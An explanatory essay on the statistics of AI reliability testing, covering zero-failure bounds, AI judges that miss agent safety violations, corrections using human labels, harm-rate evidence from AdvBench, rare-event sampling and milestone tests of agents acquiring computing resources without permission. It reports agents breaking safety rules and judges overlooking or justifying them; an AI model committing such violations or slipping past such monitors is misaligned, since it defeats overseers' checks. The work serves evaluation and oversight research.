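Some benchmarks create related tasks on purpose. Google DeepMind released a benchmark of simple questions for language models on 24 November 2026, according to LSDI's *Google lancia Humanity’s First Exam, un test per l’affidabilità degli LLM* (2026). Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts with text and images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark is meant to test whether a model can solve such tasks, and slight variations of them, every time.

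Variants reveal a weakness that exact repeats miss. A model may give the right answer to one wording a hundred times and fail when someone changes a name or a number. But variants of one question also tend to pass or fail together, so a benchmark made of them has the same problem as one with repeated runs. If 544 prompts were all unrelated, a perfect score would bound the failure rate at about 0.55%. If they formed 136 families of four, and each family always passed or failed as a whole, the bound would be 2.2%. (The family size is only an illustration.)

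Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Choosing questions this way will keep the benchmark difficult, but it also means that the scores will understate how often models answer ordinary questions correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues group twelve reliability metrics, including sensitivity to wording, under four headings. Consistency covers whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds and order of actions, and in cost. Robustness covers faulty tools, changed data formats and rephrased instructions. Predictability covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks a constraint and how badly.

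To measure these, they ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, and made tools fail with 20% probability. Most agents handled broken tools and altered formats well, but many were still sensitive to paraphrases, which are more common in use. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

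Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that passed. A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if half pass and half fail. They deliberately made the measure independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails every run gets a perfect score. The measure can therefore only supplement the failure rate in a claim about P(compliant).

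The measure also depends on the number of runs per task, because a few runs are more likely to all agree by chance than many runs are. With the variances derived above, Astra would score about 0.77 on ShellBench with three runs, 0.72 with five and 0.65 with a very large number. Two published values are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, one of which was the airline part of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Running each task five times gives 130 runs, but passing all of them would show only that an agent's failure rate on new tasks of this kind is below 11%, with 95% confidence.

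## Claw-Eval: what happens to the bound when the scorer misses violations

Every bound so far was calculated from the failures that a scorer reported. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, also measured how many failures an AI scorer can miss.

Of the 300 tasks, 161 are workflows, many of them in simulated email, calendar and customer-record systems. Another 101 involve video, images, documents or generated web pages, and 38 are consultations with a simulated client who reveals key facts only when asked. Ye and colleagues tested 14 models, running each task three times per model. Only nine of the models accept images, so the others skipped the visual tasks. Some of the ordinary tasks include safety rules, such as a ban on contacting someone or exposing a password.

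The benchmark keeps three records of each run. The execution trace lists every tool call and its result. The simulated services keep audit logs of the requests that reach them. A snapshot taken after the agent stops shows the files and other results it left. The benchmark adds the grading scripts and reference answers to the workspace only after the agent stops, so the agent cannot read them. Code then checks objective conditions, such as whether a forbidden action appears in the logs, and an AI judge scores matters such as writing quality.

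Claw-Eval multiplies a run's safety score by a weighted average of completion (80%) and recovery from tool errors (20%), and the pass mark is 0.75. A violation therefore lowers the whole score, but a run can pass with part of the task undone. The pass rate therefore does not estimate P(compliant) when compliance requires completing the whole task.

### What the AI judge overlooked

Ye and colleagues compared this combined grading with a single AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on more than 2,000 runs by five models. The combined grading found 27 safety violations, and the judge missed 12 of them (44%). It also found 118 robustness failures, where an agent did not recover from a tool error, and the judge missed 15 of those (13%).

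This judge received the full transcript, every tool call and the grader's source code, and lacked only the audit logs and the final snapshot, so the paper's term for it, "trajectory-opaque", is misleading. The relevant rule was often in the judge's input, but the judge failed to apply it to the parameters of a tool call, and its output sometimes included justifications for the agent's behavior. Robustness failures were easier to catch because they often leave an error code in the conversation.

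Two people then reviewed each disputed case without knowing which system had flagged it. They agreed with the combined grading on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 robustness cases. They also found a problem in two of 50 cases that both systems had passed, which suggests that even the better grader misses some problems. Those 50 were not a random sample of clean runs, but 4% is worrying when δ is 1%.

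In 2,000 runs, 27 violations would be a rate of 1.35%, and the 15 that the judge caught would be 0.75%. With δ = 1%, whether the agents appear to meet the claim could depend on the scorer.

### From flagged runs to actual failures

Two numbers describe a scorer's errors. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a run that broke a requirement. Specificity is the probability that it passes a compliant run, and the false-alarm rate, f, is 1 minus the specificity. (Papers about accuracy often count a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the two terms.)

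If the true failure rate is p, the scorer flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the compliant runs. The observed failure rate q is therefore

q = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p.

Solving for p gives the correction

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The denominator, s − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that flags compliant and non-compliant runs at the same rate. No correction is possible when it is 0.

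The table shows what three imperfect scorers would report.

| True failure rate | Misses 44%, no false alarms | Misses nothing, 2% false alarms | Misses 44%, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.5% | 0.28% | 2.49% | 2.27% |
| 1% | 0.56% | 2.98% | 2.54% |
| 2% | 1.11% | 3.96% | 3.07% |

Suppose an agent completes 299 runs and the scorer flags none of them. The usual 1% bound applies to the rate of flagged failures. If the scorer misses 44% of violations and raises no false alarms, the bound on the rate of actual failures is 1% / 0.56, or about 1.8%. Getting that bound back down to 1% takes 538 runs without a flag.

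That calculation treats the 44% miss rate as exact, but the estimate comes from only 27 violations, and its 95% interval runs from 25% to 65%. The bound has to allow for this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty from the limited number of runs. If the tester assigns half of the 5% error probability to each, the scorer's sensitivity could be as low as 35%, and 299 unflagged runs support a bound of only 3.5% on the violation rate.

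False alarms cause the opposite problem. With a true failure rate of 0.5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a scorer that catches every violation flags 2.49% of runs, and four out of five flags are wrong. This agent meets δ = 1%, but it would complete 299 runs without a flag only about once in 1,900 attempts. More runs don't help, since even a perfect agent would be flagged in 2% of runs.

This second error is easier to fix. In 10,000 runs the scorer would raise about 249 flags, and people can review all of them. Missed violations are harder to find because they are spread among the thousands of runs that the scorer passed.

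### Correcting the judge with human labels

In practice nobody knows s and f, so testers estimate them from runs that both people and the judge have scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. In the notation above it is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of runs that the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled compliant and non-compliant runs. Judged runs are cheap, so n can be enormous and the first term almost disappears. The other two terms depend on the human labels, which therefore limit how tight the bound can be.

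With a judge that has a 2% false-alarm rate and misses no violations, estimating a failure rate of 0.5% to within half a percentage point takes about 2,200 compliant runs labelled by people, however many runs the judge scores. By the same approximation, people scoring runs without a judge would need about 540, so using the judge here requires about four times as much human labelling.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turned the correction into a test of whether a failure rate is below a tolerated level. The test lowers the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in s and f. They also derived the condition under which the judge helps. For a true failure rate of 0.5% and δ = 1%, the condition requires a judge with no misses to have a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%, and a judge with no false alarms to catch more than about 80% of violations. These thresholds are rough because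 the method uses a normal approximation, which they warn may be imprecise for rare failures. Their introductory simulation used a tolerated failure rate of 25%, where judges are much more useful.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's failure rate without estimating s and f separately. People score a random subsample of the runs, and the tester compares their failure rate with the judge's on the same runs. The tester adds the difference to the judge's rate over all runs. If the judge's overall rate is 0.3%, and the human rate in the subsample is 0.2 percentage points higher than the judge's, the corrected estimate is 0.5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its scores track the human labels poorly, so with large samples the estimate is no worse than one based on the human labels alone.

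Arawjo, whose evalstats package includes PPI, gives a formula for how much the judge adds:

effective sample size = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)),

where N_lab is the number of human-labelled runs, N the total number of runs, and ρ the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Suppose people label 300 of 10,000 runs and the true failure rate is 0.5%. A judge that misses nothing but has 2% false alarms makes the 300 labels worth about 371. If it also misses 44% of violations, they are worth 320. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. Here ρ² is 0.197 for the first judge and 0.064 for the second.

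A judge that misses 44% of violations but raises no false alarms does better on paper, with 300 labels giving the precision that about 649 would give without the judge. But violations are so rare that 300 random labels would show perfect agreement between this judge and the human reviewers about half the time. With 30 labels, the minimum Arawjo recommends, this would happen 94% of the time. PPI would then treat the judge as perfect and estimate a violation rate of around 0.28% instead of 0.5%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one missed failure and one false alarm, so that PPI has some disagreement from which to calculate its correction.

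Arawjo's main finding is that comparing groups without correcting the judge's scores can produce false findings even when agreement looks high. In one set of simulations with pass/fail scores, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (agreement beyond chance, with 1 as the maximum) produced false findings about 37% of the time, when the test should have allowed 5%. In an example with 860 real student essays, a panel of six AI judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which many researchers would call substantial agreement. The raw judge scores showed a significant difference between essay topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected analysis (p = 0.31).

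When labels are scarce, restricting s and f to plausible ranges may improve the estimate of the failure rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this, and the best version of its method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The method accepts some bias in return for less variance, which is reasonable for an estimate but awkward for a bound that is supposed to hold 95% of the time.

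Reusing old labels is riskier. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the mix of runs changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates can differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to a set of biology questions and 0.38 on another's. In his case study, applying one model's calibration to the other could reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them, with high apparent confidence.

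Something similar could easily happen between two versions of one agent. If a developer fixes every violation the judge detects, the remaining violations will mostly be kinds it misses. The judge's sensitivity would then be lower for the new version, even though the judge had not changed.

### What 90% agreement says about a 1% claim

To check ShellBench's AI judge, Koc and colleagues sampled 290 of its decisions on individual criteria, stratified by criterion type and by the judge's verdict. Human annotators scored them without seeing the verdicts, which produced usable reference labels for 278. The judge agreed with 250 of these labels (89.9%, kappa 0.75).

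This is a respectable result, but agreement is the wrong measure for rare failures. If an agent fails in 1% of runs, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 99% of the time and catches none of the failures. If a judge with 90% agreement flags no runs, all of its errors are missed failures, so the true failure rate is 10%.

The safety decisions in ShellBench's sample show that a judge can usually agree with annotators and still miss many violations. The judge agreed with the annotators on 91 of 101 decisions. They confirmed 81 of its 84 passes and 10 of its 17 fails. But the judge normally passes safety criteria 94% of the time, so the sample contained far more fails than usual. In 10,000 typical decisions, it would pass 9,400 and fail 600. At the sample's error rates, about 336 of the passes would be violations (3 in 84), and about 353 of the fails would be correct (10 in 17). The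 judge would therefore catch only around half of the 689 violations, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. This estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on three missed violations, and the 95% interval for 3 in 84 runs from under 1% to about 10%. Still, it puts the judge close to the worst scorer in the table above.

These figures also describe single criteria, whereas a reliability claim is about whole runs. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole submissions, but they did have the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

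A larger human check would help, but it could take as much work as scoring the original 299-run test by hand. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the runs the judge passed contain a violation, people would have to review 299 of those runs, chosen at random, and find no violations.

### When code can score the run

Code can check some requirements without a judge, for example by comparing the refunds in a database with the limits in a written policy, or by searching a log for a forbidden call. According to Koc and colleagues' survey of earlier benchmarks, τ-bench compares the final database with the intended one. AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, also fails a run if the agent made changes that nobody requested, according to the same survey. If the rule is complete and the record is accurate, sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, and the zero-failure rule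 applies without correction.

Checking only the final state can miss violations. An agent may delete a record and restore it, or send a customer's address to a stranger without changing the database. Audit logs can reveal both if the agent cannot edit them. Code can also search outgoing messages for other customers' names and account numbers, but it will miss a description that identifies someone without using either. A faulty rule is wrong in the same way in every run, so extra runs won't expose it. Testers can look for such faults by planting known violations and checking whether the code catches them.

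The refund agent's claim needs both methods. Code can check every refund against the policy, while reviewers read the conversations for leaks of personal data. At five minutes each, the 299 conversations needed for δ = 1% would take about 25 hours to read. For δ = 0.1%, reviewers would need to read 2,995 conversations, which would take about 250 hours and make it very tempting to use an AI judge instead.

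## No failures on 520 harmful prompts: what a clean result shows about rare harms

Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests from 2023. A developer sends each request once to a new model, and the model produces nothing harmful. If the requests are independent draws from a larger population of harmful requests, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate (the failure rate when the only requirement is to produce no harmful output) of

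1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%,

or about one request in 174.

At that rate, a million similar requests would lead to about 5,700 harmful outputs. Even a much safer model would produce some. If the harm rate is p, the expected number of harmful outputs in N requests is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Keeping that chance below 5% over a million requests requires a harm rate below about one in 20 million. A tester would need about 58 million runs with no harmful outputs to show this with 95% confidence.

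These figures assume that the million requests resemble AdvBench. If only one in a thousand requests to a service is harmful, a million include a thousand harmful ones, and the bound allows about six harmful outputs from those. The benchmark provides no information about the other 999,000 requests.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Besides the upper bound, a developer may want to know how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safer than people feared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

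The riskier hypothesis is that the harm rate is p. The safer one is that it is half as high, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean result on n independent prompts has probability (1 − p)^n under the first hypothesis and (1 − p/2)^n under the second, so the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. With p = 1% and n = 520, the ratio is 0.073, and the odds on the riskier hypothesis fall by a factor of about 14. Kaur reports such factors in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A factor of 14 is about 3.8 bits.

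One harmful output in n prompts has a different ratio,

Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1).

The 2 appears because a prompt is twice as likely to cause harm under the riskier hypothesis. The table compares the two results for 520 prompts. Its probabilities are for someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Harm rates compared | Evidence in a clean result | Riskier hypothesis after a clean result | Evidence in one harmful output | Riskier hypothesis after one harmful output |
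|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 3.78 bits | 7% | 2.77 bits (for the safer) | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 44% | 0.63 bits (for the riskier) | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.04 bits | 49% | 0.96 bits (for the riskier) | 66% |

In the last row, a clean result provides almost no evidence for the safer hypothesis, because 520 prompts would produce no harmful outputs 95% of the time under the riskier hypothesis and 97% of the time under the safer one. A single harmful output would still nearly double the odds of the riskier hypothesis.

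A clean result and one observed failure are equally strong evidence when the failure rate is p ≈ ln 2 / n, which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. The failure is stronger evidence at lower rates, and the clean result is stronger at higher rates. Kaur uses the latter point against critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless.

When a harm rate above about 0.27% is compared with half that rate, a clean result and a single harmful output both favor the lower rate. For example, a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three. A single harmful output is fewer than either rate predicts, so it favors the 0.5% rate, and a clean result favors it more strongly.

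The conclusion about rare harms doesn't depend on the choice of a 50% improvement. If the safer hypothesis is a model that never fails, a clean result provides about twice as many bits of evidence, but that is still only 0.75 bits at a harm rate of 0.1% and 0.075 at 0.01%. A harmful output would refute that hypothesis, which Kaur treats separately as a question about what the model is able to do. One reproducible harmful output can answer that question, but a clean result on rare harms can't.

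### Where 520 prompts are enough

The same formula gives the size of benchmark that a developer needs. To multiply the odds on the riskier hypothesis by τ or less, a clean result requires

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)].

| What a clean result has to achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the riskier hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
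| Occur less than 5% of the time at this harm rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

For a harm that occurs in 1% of runs, 520 prompts are enough for the first three rows. Many everyday failures of safety training may well be that common. A developer worried about a common harm can reduce the odds tenfold with a few hundred prompts, and can calculate this before running any of them.

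The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the developer should release only after the odds on the riskier one have fallen to 1 to 100. At a harm rate of 1%, that takes 915 prompts without a failure, which is still easy. At 0.01%, it takes 92,097.

Kaur compared eight existing test suites with these requirements. The suites have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 needed to support a claim of a harm rate below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Even with no failures on the largest suite, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.14%.

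Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one. If a new model cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the suites would detect the improvement between 15% and 59% of the time. AdvBench would detect it 23% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A test with no failures can therefore be large enough to support a claim that a model's harm rate is below 1%, but far too small to support a claim that the model is twice as safe as the last version.

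The audit covers only sample size. Its harm rates are assumed and are the same for every suite, and two of the suites don't measure harmful outputs. The smallest suite, XSTest, checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

The calculation also treats the prompts as independent, although many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates. If AdvBench's prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of just 0.1 within each family, 520 of them would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence.

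AdvBench's prompts may also differ from real requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The real requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble requests from people trying to cause harm.

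Developers could fix some of this by reporting more. According to the 2023 model card for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the developer sampled five responses per prompt, while a user receives one, and the card doesn't include the count needed to work out how often that one response would be harmful. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

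### Why very low failure rates defeat testing alone

Aircraft engineers faced the same limit much earlier. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing would justify such a figure.

They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

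t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that passes a test without failing has even odds of running for the same length of time again without failing. Even odds of running for 10⁹ hours without failure therefore require 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

After 520 clean runs, there are even odds that the next 520 will also be clean, but only about a 0.05% probability that the next million will be. These estimates are rather pessimistic because their starting assumption gives a lot of weight to high failure rates. Using the Jeffreys prior instead raises the probability of a million clean runs to about 2.3%, which is still low.

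Littlewood and Strigini then considered other evidence, such as a company's record. If all of its last n products met the requirement, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. That is far below the near-certainty people want for an aircraft, and it assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

Redundancy also helps less than one might hope, because when several teams write separate versions of a program to cover for each other's mistakes, the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining these sources of evidence with a clean test justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but in their view not dramatically more. Better statistics can't make up for the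 shortage of evidence.

People often quote the paper as if it had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini objected to this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence someone can practically collect about it. Fast computers had also made long simulated tests much easier to run, so the remaining doubt had moved to whether the simulation and the program that checks the results were correct. The same doubt applies to an AI agent tested with a million simulated runs and an AI judge.

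Conservative Bayesian inference is a more recent way to use partial prior evidence. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident, before any testing, that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. A full Bayesian analysis would need a complete prior distribution, which few people could justify. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the conservative method as taking the least favourable result across all priors that fit the assessor's statements.

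With that 90% statement and 520 clean runs, the least favourable prior puts 90% of its weight at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above the bound under test. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.24%, compared with 0.57% from the test alone. However, confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% stays at 90% no matter how many clean runs follow, because the remaining 10% could lie just above 0.1%, where clean runs are almost as likely. Raising that confidence would require more prior knowledge. For a new language model, the only obvious source for even the first 90% is the record of an earlier version.

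Better-targeted tests may be more promising. Kaur's analysis covers a red-team campaign, in which an expert spends days trying to obtain one harmful output. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then provides 3.17 bits of evidence for safety, as much as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together provide only 2.92 bits.

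These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. The 90% would have to come from campaigns against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and developers almost never report this figure. The expert's hundred messages count as one trial, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

### Searching for likely failures

A tester who can guess where failures are likely can test there more often and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks involve deleting data, and the tester gives those tasks half of 1,000 runs. Ten of the 500 deletion runs fail, and none of the others do. Deletion tasks are 50 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50. The estimated failure rate is (10/50)/1,000, or 0.02%. A plain random sample of 1,000 tasks from an agent with that failure rate would contain no failures 82%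 of the time.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, each failure gets a weight equal to the task's probability in use divided by its probability in the test, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. The estimate is unbiased as long as every task that can fail has some chance of being selected.

An upper bound is harder to improve than an estimate. In the example, 500 clean runs on the other tasks show only that those tasks fail less than 0.6% of the time, with 95% confidence. If the tester is wrong about where the failures are, the true rate could be 30 times the estimate.

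In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict from the starting conditions whether a simulated agent would fail. They studied two agents, one that drove a car and one that kept a human figure upright. The finished agents failed too rarely to supply training data for the predictor. After 300,000 training runs, the human figure fell about once in 110,000 runs. The team therefore trained the predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agents, which failed more often.

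The search for a failure drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. In the median case, it took 198 times fewer runs than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the human figure. Estimating the failure rate was harder because the runs had to cover every kind of failure. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% probability, took 750 runs for driving and 15,000 for the human figure, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 under random testing.

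The method assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to those of earlier versions. If training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may assign it a low probability, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

With language models, researchers have mainly applied the idea to variation between answers to the same request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a copy of a model altered to make harmful responses more likely. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This method produced estimates that matched those from plain sampling, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were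 enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

Their experiments also show how much a single pass through a benchmark can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

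The method needs a reliable judge and access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Angell and colleagues tested only small models on single questions. They suggest extending the method to conversations using a simulated user, but an agent that calls tools would also add randomness from its environment.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of an altered copy. The model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method duplicates partial answers that look likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' statistical weights to keep the estimate unbiased. On one prompt that led a very small story-writing model to produce a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts,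 the best version of the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

The average estimate over 40 repeats was within 4% of the reference value, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the standard deviation of single estimates exceeded the probability being measured, even with 14,336 samples each. When Liu and colleagues grouped the partial answers at random instead of by apparent risk, 91% of the estimates were exactly zero. A zero estimate from a weighted method is not the same as observing no failures, and the zero-failure rule doesn't apply to it.

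### Forecasting from graded scores

A developer who expects a million requests needs to know about the most dangerous one, which probably isn't in the test set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting the most dangerous request from estimating the probability of one particular event.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare harmful behaviors from a few hundred test requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Pass/fail scores provide nothing to extrapolate from if every test comes back clean, so they scored each request by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behavior. Two requests that the model refuses may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a thousand, and the second is a warning that a pass/fail score would miss.

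The forecast concentrates on the highest scores:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request.
2. Convert each one to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the share of interest, such as one request in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. If they follow the Gumbel type, the plot is close to a straight line at the top end.

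In terms of p, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the worst request by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, the worst of 10,000 requests has a probability of 0.2% and the worst of 100,000 has 1.7%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

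The same scores also give the risk over many requests. If request i has elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single request is likely to cause harm.

The forecasts were tested on requests written by a language model, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. With 900 test requests and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

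As a shortcut, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly, although a model could convey the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. There, in 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The faster estimates from Angell and colleagues could replace the shortcut. The researchers used scores for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results.

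The forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source, and that nobody adjusts their requests in response to the model's answers. They also assume that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. Such forecasts can warn a developer early of a problem, but they can't replace the bound in a reliability claim.

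### What an agent keeps when it fails

The estimates so far treat each use as a separate event. But an agent that fails at a dangerous task can often try again, and the risk then depends heavily on how much of its earlier work remains.

Some developers test for dangerous abilities by dividing a task, such as acquiring computing resources without permission, into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and check whether it passes. A run is clean if the agent does not pass. In a four-milestone test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, two early Gemini models each made ten unaided runs at every milestone and never passed one.

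In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used those 40 clean runs to calculate how many attempts an agent can make while there is still 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing all four milestones is at most 1%. They count each try at one milestone as an attempt. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

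After forty clean runs, the agent's chance of passing each milestone could still be as high as 8.8%. If that chance is p at every milestone, the probability of forty clean runs is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 2.5% at p = 8.8%. The chance of passing four milestones in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. (Unequal chances could also fit the record, but equal ones give the highest probability of passing all four.)

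If a failure erases all progress, the agent must pass four times in a row to complete the task. In B attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a run could start, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.006%. This reaches 1% at 166 starting places, or 169 attempts. This bound is slightly too high because it counts some starting places the agent couldn't use. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts.

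If the agent keeps its progress, the four passes can have any number of failures between them. There are 210 ways to choose four attempts out of ten, and only seven of them are consecutive. The chance of at least four passes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the limit is ten. After 169 attempts, the chance would be over 99.9%, even though the test record is the same.

If the agent can save its work after the second milestone but not after the first or third, the same counting argument gives a limit of 20 attempts, which is between the other two limits. How fast extra attempts add risk also depends on how much progress a failure erases. With an 8.8% chance of success per attempt at each milestone, going from five attempts to ten multiplies the risk by about 3.4 if failures erase all progress and by nearly 30 if they erase none.

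The difference grows over long periods. Suppose a tester wants to show, again with 97.5% confidence, that an agent has at most a 0.01% chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts. The tester needs about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. Many real agents are probably closer to the second case, because files, passwords and notes from a failed attempt often remain for the next one.

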